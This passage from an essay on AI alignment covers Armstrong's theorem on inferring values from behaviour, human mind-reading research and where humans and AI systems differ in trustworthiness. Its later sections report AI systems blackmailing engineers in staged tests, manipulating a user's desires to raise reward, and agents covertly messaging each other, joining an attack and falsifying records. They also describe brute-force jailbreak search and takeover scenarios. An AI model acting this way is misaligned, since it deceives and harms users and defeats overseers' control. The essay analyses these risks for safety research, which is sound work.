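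Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's claim that no set of facts about what *is* implies what *ought* to be without a further assumption. In their case, the facts are about behaviour, and the "ought" is the reward function that an AI should pursue on someone's behalf. The further assumptions, which they call normative assumptions, are beliefs about what people want or how rational they are, and observation alone can't supply them.

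The economist Paul Samuelson proposed a very strong assumption of this kind in 1938, when he suggested defining preferences by choices. On that definition, if Nora eats cake at midnight, she prefers it, so she can't be making a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him.

### How people get around the theorem

People work out what others want all the time, which seems to refute the theorem. In *Is my result wrong?*, Armstrong raises this objection to his own result. He can watch somebody, guess what they want and predict what they will do next, and they will often agree that he guessed correctly. He writes that "it seems I've done the impossible: go from behaviour to preferences".

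He answers that people don't rely on behaviour alone. Evolution has given everyone roughly the same mental machinery for interpreting others, which he calls an empathy module. Two people watching Nora reach similar conclusions because their modules are similar. Nora agrees with them because she uses the same kind of module to interpret herself. The conclusions also help predict her behaviour, since the machinery for prediction evolved together with the machinery for empathy.

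The theorem and the objection are therefore both correct. Nobody can infer what a person wants from behaviour without making assumptions, and people share enough assumptions to infer what others want. Psychologists have found some of these assumptions in experiments. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, participants judged what others liked from their choices, and a model that works backwards from choices to preferences predicted those judgements. The participants did not expect the people choosing to be perfectly rational.

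Armstrong gives the example of programmers who want a program to detect clickbait, which is roughly anything people are likely to click on but don't really want to read. The programmers collect examples, train a neural network on them and adjust it until the results look right. They can't observe whether readers *really* want an article, so at each stage they add their own judgement about what readers want, though this may feel like ordinary debugging. Armstrong thinks adding their judgement is fine as long as they know they are doing it and check whether their users would agree.

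He gives several reasons why the theorem still matters for AI:

- Empathy works only in typical situations. It may fail for people who have altered their own minds or merged with machines. Armstrong's idea of "typical" is broad, since it includes seventh-century China and, even more so, the aliens in Star Trek, who are mostly exaggerated humans.
- Empathy modules differ somewhat between people and cultures. For example, in a 1984 study by Joan Miller, Americans tended to explain an action by the person's character, while Indians gave more weight to the circumstances.
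- An AI has no empathy module unless somebody finds a way to give it one. According to Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a superintelligent AI could predict and manipulate people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational. He adds that "It would not be wrong."

People thus escape the theorem through something that a machine may lack.

### Files, poker and three buttons

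A commenter on *Is my result wrong?* argued that the same reasoning would prove that computers have no files. A physicist could predict everything a computer does from its transistors without mentioning files, and there are many ways to assign "files" to the same pattern of voltages. But computers do have files, in the sense that talking about files is a useful way to describe them. The commenter thought that humans have values in the same sense.

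This is a good objection to the claim that people have no values, which opens *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an early version of the argument. But it doesn't refute the theorem. To find the files, the physicist needs a rule such as "files are what appears in the file viewer", and she can't get that rule from the transistors. The commenter suggested a similar rule for values, that people's actions serve their values better than most other possible actions would. That rule excludes the possibility that Nora is anti-rational or wants nothing, but it doesn't settle whether she wants the midnight cake, which a helpful AI would need to know.

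Another critic argued that Armstrong's proposal faces the same problem. Armstrong had hoped that developers could extract the assumptions people already use instead of working out the right ones from scratch. But an observer would have to infer these assumptions from behaviour too, and they are no easier to identify than the wants themselves.

Armstrong replied that developers could look inside the brain. Two people can behave identically for different reasons, and the theorem concerns only their behaviour. He and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has three kings and two tens, which only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to lose to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. If Alice were a program, an engineer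 could look inside and see which calculation she had made.

However, the engineer would have to assume that a variable called "probability of winning" represents what its name suggests, and brains have no named variables. Even complete knowledge of a mechanism can leave its wants unclear. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a machine that keeps pressing one button until somebody flips a switch, then keeps pressing another. Flipping the switch might be like coercive brain surgery, which stops the machine from doing what it wants. It might also free the machine from a tiresome duty, or change what gives it pleasure. The full program is only a few lines long and fits all three descriptions.

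Part of the disagreement is over whether there is a fact about what a person wants. Armstrong regards "Nora wants cake" as an interpretation that people choose to adopt for some purpose. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, treats values as psychological facts. On either view, an AI can't determine what Nora wants only by watching her eat. If De Font-Reaulx is right, neuroscience might one day settle the question, though someone would still have to decide which facts about her brain count as wanting.

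### How accurately people read each other

The human test requires people to be able to do what the theorem seems to forbid, which is to work out what someone wants from their behaviour. People can do this, but less well than they tend to think.

Doctors often have to ask a relative what an unconscious patient would have wanted. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports on 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined emergencies, and 2,595 relatives or other representatives tried to predict their answers. The representatives were right about 68% of the time, and those chosen by the patients did no better than those assigned by law. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of dementia care research, gives a similar median accuracy of 71%, with results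 ranging from 33% to 100%.

Even these numbers may overstate how well representatives predict what patients want. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and representatives considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. The representatives were right in 96% of cases, mostly because nearly every patient wanted the drug. Five patients would have refused it, and their representatives predicted only one of those refusals. Across four such scenarios, the representatives were right 76.5% of the time, but their agreement with patients ranged from only −0.02 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

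Shalowitz and colleagues compared the representatives with a simple rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. On a set of easier scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the representatives 78.4%. So on these questions, knowing the patient gave no advantage over knowing what most people want. A machine could apply the same rule without having any empathy.

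Reading someone's thoughts from moment to moment is harder. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, partners wrote down what they had been thinking and guessed what the other had written. Judges gave two points for a guess with essentially the same content as the written thought and one for a similar guess. On average, the men earned about 20% of the possible points for guessing their partners' thoughts.

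In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley ran 25 experiments to test whether people understand someone better by imagining themselves in that person's place. Some of the experiments involved predicting a spouse's preferences. About two-thirds of the people surveyed beforehand expected the technique to improve accuracy, but the experiments showed no consistent sign that it did. Talking to the other person did help. The paper also describes a 1987 study in which spouses would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately by assuming that their partner agreed with them. Much of people's success at predicting each other's preferences may therefore come from being alike, which doesn't help an AI unless its preferences resemble ours.

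Words also matter a great deal for working out what someone is thinking. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which people guessed the thoughts of someone on film. People who only heard the speaker did about as well as those who also saw the picture, while those who saw the picture but couldn't make out the words did much worse.

In Hodges and Kezer's own study, 326 White American students guessed the thoughts of nine men who had grown up in the Middle East. Hodges and Kezer expected negative stereotypes to mislead the students, but students whose guesses were more stereotypical were more accurate. The stereotypes turned out to be less negative than expected, and the men were all students at American institutions. The interviews also included topics that Americans associate with Middle Eastern men, which may have made stereotypical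 guesses more useful than usual. So the study shows that people can read one another to some extent across a fairly small cultural gap.

### Giving a machine the missing assumptions

In Armstrong's own plan, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute (2019), people supply the assumptions and definitions, and the AI does most of the inferring. If people supply a plausible but wrong model of human error, it can do a lot of damage. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, cite a proof that in some settings, even an arbitrarily small mistake about how people choose can cause an almost arbitrarily large mistake about what they want.

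Schwarzer and colleagues instead propose learning from examples in which the goal is already known. Each example contains some behaviour, along with situations labelled by how well they satisfy the person's goal. One neural network summarises the behaviour, and another uses the summary to predict how good any new situation would be. If people in the examples tend to stop short of what they are reaching for, the networks can learn to allow for that without anyone having to write down a theory of human error.

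With enough examples, the method's guesses become as good as the behaviour allows. In simulated robotics tasks, it could infer the goal even from very poor demonstrations, as long as they contained some information about it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the labels contain the normative assumption. A researcher who tells somebody to move a block to a target can be fairly sure of that person's goal, but nobody can label Nora's life in the same way. Researchers could ask her what she wants, but they would have to assume that her answers are right.

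The method also requires people to behave the same way during training and later use. A system trained on people who know what they are doing could misread what a beginner wants, and Armstrong's unusual situations would be even harder for it to interpret.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still discovering what they like. For example, an app might recommend films to a viewer who is trying out different genres. If the app assumes only that the viewer's choices will improve with practice, so that the enjoyment they miss per film shrinks towards zero, it can learn to recommend films nearly as good as their favourites by copying their latest choice. But under that assumption, no method can guarantee that the app will learn how much the viewer likes everything else. Someone who has settled on thrillers may like comedies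 almost as much or may loathe them, and their choices will look the same.

The app can learn more if it assumes more. Suppose the viewer's chance of choosing a genre grows exponentially with how much they expect to enjoy it, and these expectations become accurate over time. The app can then estimate how much more the viewer enjoys one genre than another from how often they choose each. On one natural scale, a genre they choose 2.7 times as often is worth one more unit of enjoyment. But this estimate depends on the added assumption, which, if applied to Nora, would count every midnight cake as evidence that she wants it.

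Biases that never fade are harder to deal with. Suppose a restaurant is good on half of a customer's visits, but the customer remembers half of the bad visits as good, so it seems good 75% of the time. Another customer has a perfect memory and a restaurant that really is good 75% of the time. Both would make the same choices equally often. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than a coin toss at telling two such people apart.

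An observer who intervenes can provably detect confirmation bias, the tendency to dismiss evidence against what one already believes. The observer makes the person's usual choice fail several times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on it, whereas a strongly biased person explains the failures away and returns to it. The test doesn't detect every bias. Someone who overlooks some good outcomes but notices every bad one reacts to the failures just as an unbiased person does.

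Few people would want an assistant that ruined their dinners to study them, and a friend would ask how the evening went. Biechy and colleagues don't let their observer use people's reports of their experiences, partly because an AI that relies on such reports may reinforce the user's mistakes. That risk is real, but the research on human mind-reading suggests that an observer who can't ask lacks one of the best sources of information.

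### Inferring values from other values

Even a perfect interpreter of behaviour would miss most of what people care about, because most of it concerns situations they never face. De Font-Reaulx has never had to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, but he would strongly prefer not to find one there. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same way, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone values, such as health.

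He proposes that AI systems should infer some values from others in the same way. An outcome's value is its worth in itself, plus the value it adds by changing the chances of other things the person values. Suppose Miriam values avoiding the flu at 100 points, and a vaccination would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. Then being vaccinated is worth 6 points to her, even if she doesn't care about it for its own sake. An AI that sees her get the vaccine can infer that she wants to avoid the flu and would probably want other protection against it.

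This helps with situations that have never occurred, including new kinds of catastrophe. It makes Armstrong's worry about unusual situations less serious, at least when familiar values settle them. But it can't replace the missing assumptions. If every value in the calculation changes sign, the calculation is still consistent, but it now describes Miriam as someone who wants the flu and keeps choosing badly. De Font-Reaulx assumes from the start that people act to get what they want.

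False beliefs cause a further problem, which de Font-Reaulx leaves open. Someone may want to smoke only because they wrongly believe it is harmless. An AI could understand this person completely and still not know whether to bring them cigarettes.

### What language models have picked up from text

Language models learn from text in which people often explain what they and others want. Novels, diaries and advice columns describe, for example, people who ate cake and wished they hadn't. So a model doesn't have to infer what people want from behaviour alone. It can also learn people's interpretations of behaviour and the assumptions behind them. This is similar to learning from labelled examples, except that millions of writers supplied the labels for other purposes.

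A current model that reads a description of Nora's meals can easily suggest that she eats the midnight cake against her better judgement. It would now be hard to argue that machines can't work out what people want in ordinary situations like this one.

Developers also train models on people's choices between possible answers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare this training to inverse reinforcement learning and say it has helped models follow instructions. But it depends on the assumption that people's choices are a reliable guide to what they want. Biechy and colleagues point out that models trained to win approval tend to repeat users' assumptions back to them, so a model may learn what people like to hear instead of what they would want on reflection.

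Strictly speaking, the theorem still applies, because writing is behaviour too. An observer could suppose that everyone writes the opposite of what they mean. Developers avoid this by accepting people's ordinary interpretations as roughly correct, which is a normative assumption, though a very reasonable one.

The remaining worries are the ones Armstrong raised about people. A model that has learned how people interpret each other has also learned their mistakes, and the written record overrepresents some cultures. There is also little reliable text about what people would want after merging with a machine. Some of this is easier for an AI than for a doctor with an unconscious patient, because it can usually ask the person what they want.

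### Knowing what people want and acting on it

None of these methods makes an AI *care* about what it has learned. A commenter in the online discussion *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil* expected any sufficiently intelligent AI to learn human values, but expected an unaligned one to use this knowledge only to account for people in its plans. The models that blackmailed engineers in Anthropic's staged scenarios showed how this might look, since blackmail works only if the blackmailer knows what the victim wants to avoid.

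People can also understand others without being kind to them. Hodges and Kezer note that any good con artist uses an accurate reading of another person's thoughts for unkind purposes. The published research may make understanding and kindness seem more closely linked than they are, because many of the studies involve people who usually have a reason to help. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links*, a review of this research, counted 79 studies that used the standard test of how well people infer thoughts. Of these, 24 involved romantic couples and six involved carers or counsellors.

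Even an AI built to satisfy people's wants could misuse what it knows. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an AI that can manipulate someone into wanting something else. Suppose it is 99% sure that Nora's wants would stay the same underneath, and gives a 1% chance that the new craving would be what she truly wants. If it leaves her alone, it expects to score 10 points. If it gives her a craving that it can easily satisfy, it expects to score 1,000 points if the craving counts and 9 if it doesn't. On average, that is

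0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 9 = 18.91,

so it manipulates her, although it is almost certain that she wouldn't want it to.

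## How people differ from AI systems, and when the difference matters

The human test works only if people do what an impossibility argument rules out. People obviously learn from examples and do many kinds of work, but whether they are an example of *alignment* is more controversial. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* describes a culture clash between researchers who argue from theory that powerful AIs will seek power and pursue their goals ruthlessly, and opponents who point out that people and language models can clearly behave otherwise. The theorists reply that present behaviour is a poor guide to how future AIs will behave.

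### Are people aligned?

Some alignment researchers think people are the best available evidence about how to align a mind. Millions of people care about strangers, their friends and their dogs. Each of them came to care through physical causes, so a process that produces caring minds exists, even if nobody can describe it yet.

The process also seems to need little guidance. Genes can't specify which people a child will grow up to love. On this view, they build a brain that learns from fairly crude rewards, such as sweetness and comfort, and most children come to love their families anyway. AI developers also have only crude rewards to work with.

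The example refutes any argument that a mind trained with imperfect rewards can't come to care about others. It doesn't show that a company could repeat the process. (Birds proved that flight was possible long before anybody built an aeroplane.)

How well the process that shapes people's values works depends on the standard used to judge it. Evolution favours genes that spread, and by that standard people's use of contraception is a failure. By the standard of human values, people succeed automatically, because "human values" means whatever most people turned out to value. A more useful standard is how much people care about what *other* people want, and by that standard the results are mixed.

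Most people care far more about themselves and their families than about strangers, and some care about hardly anyone but themselves. Optimists see this variation as good news because it suggests that caring can be selected for. Finding the most caring of 1,024 people takes only ten rounds of keeping the more caring half, and developers could select AI systems much more heavily than that.

Care may also depend on circumstances. Hardly anyone gets the chance to gain enormous power by betraying everyone who trusts them, so the fact that few people do it is weak evidence about what they would do if they could. Suppose anyone who had been kind for 25 years received a button that gave them control of the world. Many people wouldn't press it, but some would, and their records until then would look the same as everyone else's. People have almost total power over farm animals and treat many of them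 badly. But parents have almost total power over babies too, and most use it lovingly, so care can survive a huge difference in power.

*Human safety problem* lists human counterparts of familiar AI problems, such as drug addiction, which corresponds to an AI system exploiting a flaw in its rewards. It also quotes a description of a human as "a really badly designed AI". In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai suspects that human values break down in unfamiliar situations, much as machine-learning systems do. Even a well-meaning AI could cause this by giving people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up.

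### A person with unlimited power

Few people would let a randomly chosen stranger rule the universe. In an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith asks what follows from applying a standard argument about AI to people.

The argument is that value is fragile. Two sets of values can agree about everyday cases and still disagree completely about the best possible future. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both approve of painkillers. But with unlimited power, a classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian might prefer it empty. So if an AI's values differ even slightly from ours, the argument goes, the future it builds will be worthless to us. The usual example is an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

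Carlsmith points out that this argument isn't limited to AI. Yudkowsky counts it as a disaster if people spend eternity having wonderful experiences in machines, cut off from reality, but several of Carlsmith's friends would be quite happy with that. By this reasoning, those friends are no better than the paperclip AI from Yudkowsky's point of view. The argument also implies that people shouldn't trust their own future selves, since falling in love or reading a book might change their values a little.

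Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks plenty of people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. If so, small differences in values don't always ruin the future, and anyone who uses the argument against AI has to explain how large a difference would be enough to ruin it. An AI's values might still differ too much, because it doesn't share the similar bodies, genes and upbringings that humans have, so the human test weakens the argument but doesn't refute it.

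Carlsmith also thinks "safe with unlimited power" is a very high standard. People have never met it, and they live together peacefully partly because they don't have to trust their neighbours with that much power.

A commenter on the essay applied a similar test to the claim that adding powerful beings with different values is bad for everyone else. Every newborn child has different goals from its neighbours and will slightly reduce their share of power. The commenter thought the argument must be flawed if it applies equally to ordinary population growth. That seems right, but babies are born helpless and grow up over many years among people who can correct them, while an AI system might be powerful from its first day.

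### A one-in-a-million failure, a billion times

Suppose that a system fails seriously once in a million uses, and that the failures are independent.

| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | almost 100% |

A professional who makes 100 decisions a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years makes a million decisions. If one decision in a million leads to a serious failure, we should expect one such failure in that career and a thousand from an AI system used a billion times.

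Großmann argues that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough because of this kind of accumulation. It may also fall short because a system able to copy itself could spread a single failure to many others, and because competition may favour systems that perform well at the expense of alignment.

But a thousand human professionals would also have a thousand failures between them. If an AI system takes over their work and fails equally often, the total doesn't change. Scale matters more when AI makes an activity so quick and inexpensive that people do far more of it. Großmann gives the example of official comments and applications, which used to take enough time and money to keep their number manageable.

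The difference matters most when even one failure would be intolerable. To keep the chance of any failure in a billion uses down to 1%, the failure rate must be about one in 100 billion. To be 95% confident of that rate, a tester would need about 300 billion independent tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use. A developer might therefore want a proof instead of more tests, which makes the theorems about verification relevant again. Those theorems don't rule out proofs about systems that developers have designed to be easy to check.

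Scale does less to make a concern of the theorem that every language model gets some question wrong, since that question may almost never come up. Großmann's conclusion also depends on how much harm each failure does. A thousand fatal drug doses are far worse than a thousand bad restaurant recommendations, and Großmann accepts that many applications don't need perfect behaviour.

### Copies that fail together

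A bank may require three officers to approve a large payment. If each has a 1% chance of falling for a particular forged letter, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three fall for it is one in a million. If the officers are three copies of one AI model and all read the letter in the same way, the chance is 1%.

Like AI systems, people can make the same mistakes as one another, especially if they trained at the same school or are caught up in the same bank run. But no two people are exact copies, and institutions rely heavily on this when they ask for a second opinion.

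Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem about a program that does the opposite of what a trusted AI predicts still applies when the AI is checked by copies of itself. People can avoid the problem by asking somebody the program wasn't built to contradict, and a different AI could also fill that role. An exact copy can't, because it runs the same code on the same question and also answers "don't know". So a company that uses ten copies of a model to check one another may have little more protection than if it used one.

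Failures can also spread when systems communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in an OpenAI evaluation, roughly 1,200 AI agents meant to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the same attack.

Großmann argues more generally that alignment doesn't "compose", meaning that a group of aligned agents may not be aligned as a group. In one experiment Großmann describes, teams of AI agents met business goals better than single agents but scored worse on ethics. Both the teams and the single agents used models trained to follow Claude's constitution. Groups of people have this problem too. Decent employees can work for a company that poisons a river, especially if each sees only a small part of what the company does.

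### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Most trust between people is provisional. A charity that hires a dishonest bookkeeper can dismiss her, recover some of the money and check references more carefully next time. If an AI system gains enough power to prevent people from correcting it, they won't be able to remove it or use what they learned to choose a better one.

This changes how much the theorem about inferring wants matters. No method can rule out a bad first guess, but that hardly matters when an AI wrongly serves Nora cake, because it can apologise and bring her fruit. The lack of a guarantee is alarming if the AI's first guess decides how a whole society will live from then on.

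When power is irreversible, the argument that tests can't show how a system will behave later also becomes relevant again. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith says developers first have to make an AI follow instructions where failure is safe, and then make sure this behaviour carries over to situations where failure would be catastrophic. Carlsmith expects the second step to be much easier if developers can also stop the AI from faking good behaviour in the safe situations. But the dangerous situations may include something the safe ones didn't, such as a real opportunity to take control.

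Citizens have a version of this problem with every new head of government, since nobody can test beforehand how a candidate will behave in office. Democracies use elections, courts and term limits, which help only if people can still remove a leader who turns out badly. People also have some idea of what leaders tend to want. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that strange motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation, but argues that an AI can be hard to predict without being unsafe. Current systems may already have strange motives that still produce good behaviour in many situations their developers never tried. This is somewhat reassuring, but if the good behaviour first fails when an AI is able to take over, people might not be able to correct it.

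### Options that people can't imagine

A much more intelligent AI might have to choose between options no human could understand, whereas the relatives of an unconscious patient at least know what a ventilator is. Conitzer illustrates this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* by supposing that ants had somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests. Conitzer assumes that the humans faithfully do whatever the ants' method of alignment makes them do, and asks whether this would serve the ants well.

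In one story, the humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. They never study disease, because the ants have no concept of it, so when an infection arrives the colonies die. In another, the humans are free to act as they like, but get their satisfaction from killing anteaters. To have anteaters to kill, they breed them on enormous farms, which the ants can't understand, and release them beside the colonies.

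Limiting the humans to actions that ants can recognise would prevent the farms. Humans could then lead infected ants away from the others, but they couldn't develop a drug against the fungus. In the most ambitious story, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. It debates whether ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that this question has an answer, since a creature that could understand it would be very different from an ant.

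The theorem about inferring wants applies even to people when nobody can understand the option being judged. People otherwise get around the theorem because they share assumptions about what others want and can ask, but neither helps here. A computer can check a proof that no person could read, but it can't check whether such an option is good for people, because nobody can state "good for people" precisely enough.

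Conitzer doesn't claim to have proved that alignment is impossible, and allows that there may be better arrangements than the ones in the stories. The human case also suggests that the problem isn't hopeless, since a good vet serves a dog's interests even though the dog can't understand vaccination. However, the vet relies on human ideas about what is good for dogs, not on the dog's instructions. The example is encouraging if alignment means being treated well, but Conitzer thinks people usually mean keeping some control over the future, which the dog doesn't have.

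The comparison with ants applies only to AI that is vastly more intelligent than people in every way. An AI might be dangerous merely because it is very fast or very good at engineering, and Conitzer considers this more realistic than AI surpassing people only slightly. People could still understand many of the options open to such an AI. The ordinary difficulties of stating and inferring what people want would remain, but the ant problem mostly wouldn't arise.

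### Looking for the worst case

Many impossibility theorems concern cases so contrived that nobody would meet them by accident. This is less reassuring if somebody is looking for them.

Suppose a random string of text has a one-in-a-million chance of making a model ignore its safety training. An attacker who tries a million strings has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and an attacker who tries ten million is almost certain to succeed. A con artist can't do this to a bank clerk, who would soon become suspicious. But an attacker with a copy of a model can restart it after every failure, and a string that works on one copy will often work on all of them.

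Großmann cites a proof by Sarah Ball and colleagues that some language models have harmful prompts that no fast filter can distinguish from harmless ones. This is a worst-case result about specially constructed models, but attackers have a reason to look for such prompts in ordinary models too. Großmann also cites a result that if an AI can't tell honest users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the honest users will also help the malicious ones. A locksmith who teaches evening classes has the same problem. People accept that risk because one class trains few burglars, so the difference in scale between a locksmith and an AI matters here too.

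An AI's search can turn a reviewer's rare error into a likely one, even if the AI means no harm and the reviewer is as careful as ever. Suppose an AI proposes plans to a human reviewer who badly overrates one plan in a million. If the AI picks its plans at random, the reviewer will rarely approve a terrible one. But suppose it considers ten million plans and submits the one that the reviewer would rate highest. The reviewer would badly overrate about ten of them, and the AI may well submit one of those.

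Tax lawyers do something similar when they search the law for loopholes. Legislators can close a loophole after they notice it, and people can run a country quite well with an imperfect tax code. The same approach works for AI if the damage is small and people discover it quickly. When neither is true, replying that worst cases are rare isn't enough.

### Ways in which AI systems are easier to trust

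Other differences make AI models easier to study than people. Developers can restart a copy of a model from the same point, change a single detail and compare the results. Repeating this many times can show what caused the model's behaviour, which a record of past conduct often can't. If a bookkeeper steals, nobody can return her to the previous morning, remove one of her debts and see whether she steals again.

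Investigators can also read an AI system's written reasoning. In its investigation at OpenAI, METR obtained about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, far more than a detective usually gets from a gang. But there was so much text that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Some of the agents under investigation had also found ways to falsify parts of their records.

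Developers have more control over what they reward than parents or evolution had. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and everyday life still does. Developers can try to reward only good behaviour, and they can monitor an AI's actions and even its thinking much more closely than anyone can monitor a child's. The essay leans towards the view that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, partly because people who seize power are likely to be unusually ruthless.

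Forethought acknowledges two important qualifications. Developers increasingly train AI systems on automated tasks that reward success but not kindness. And if an AI did seize power, that would show some of its training had failed, so the good behaviour of AI systems in general would be a poor guide to what this one would do. Forethought also acknowledges that future AI values are much more uncertain than human ones.

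Developers can also discard a bad system and build another, or choose the best of many, but their choice is only as reliable as the test they use. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is trustworthy, and the test passes every trustworthy candidate and 1% of the others. Of a thousand candidates, about eleven will pass, and ten of them will be untrustworthy. The optimists' point about choosing the most caring of 1,024 people has the same weakness, since a good con artist might be chosen.

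These advantages are most useful against arguments that assume people can see only a system's behaviour, and less useful when the system in question doesn't exist yet. *AI safety seems hard to measure* compares research on today's systems to testing medicines only on mice, because a weaker system may lack the abilities, such as skilled deception, that researchers most need to study. Even success with human-like AI might not carry over to AI far beyond human ability, which the essay compares to first contact with aliens.

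### Whether equal power and institutions can be arranged for AI

Perhaps people are safe to live with mainly because nobody is much stronger than everybody else, and because laws and customs restrain those who would do harm. If so, the human example suggests a way to live with minds that aren't entirely good, but shows little about whether a mind can be good.

Different goals don't have to lead to conflict. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* points out that simple economic models rarely predict war, even though they treat strangers as having no goals in common. Fighting is riskier and more wasteful than trade, so parties who can negotiate usually do better by making a deal.

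A deal requires each side to have something to offer, or at least enough strength to seriously harm the other in a fight. If AI systems could do everything people do, better and more cheaply, people might have neither. Carlsmith makes a related point about the hope that competing AIs would keep one another in check. A balance of power between AIs that care about staples and AIs that care about thumbtacks might be stable and still leave no room for people.

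Rough equality is easier to arrange while AI systems depend on people. Developers can limit how much each system may spend, which computers it can reach and how long it can run without approval. They can also use separately trained models to check one another, so that one flaw is less likely to affect all of them. Like a bank's requirement for a second signature, these measures don't require proof of good values. But they cost money and make the systems less useful, so a company in a hurry will be tempted to drop them.

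Institutions are harder to extend to AI, because most of them assume that their members are human. Prison would do little to deter a program that someone can copy, and an agent that owns nothing has little reason to fear a fine. Großmann proposes keeping the people and companies that deploy AI agents identifiable and responsible for what the agents do, so that punishment at least falls on someone it can affect. Großmann also recommends continually monitoring AI's effects on society instead of certifying systems once. This is sensible, but it helps only with harms that people can notice and reverse.

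Institutions also serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If machines replaced people in most of these roles, institutions could gradually stop serving human interests even if every AI system obeyed its orders.

Perfect obedience could even make the balance of power among people worse, because an army of obedient machines would not refuse orders. A would-be dictator has always needed thousands of people to carry out orders, and some coups have failed because soldiers refused to shoot.
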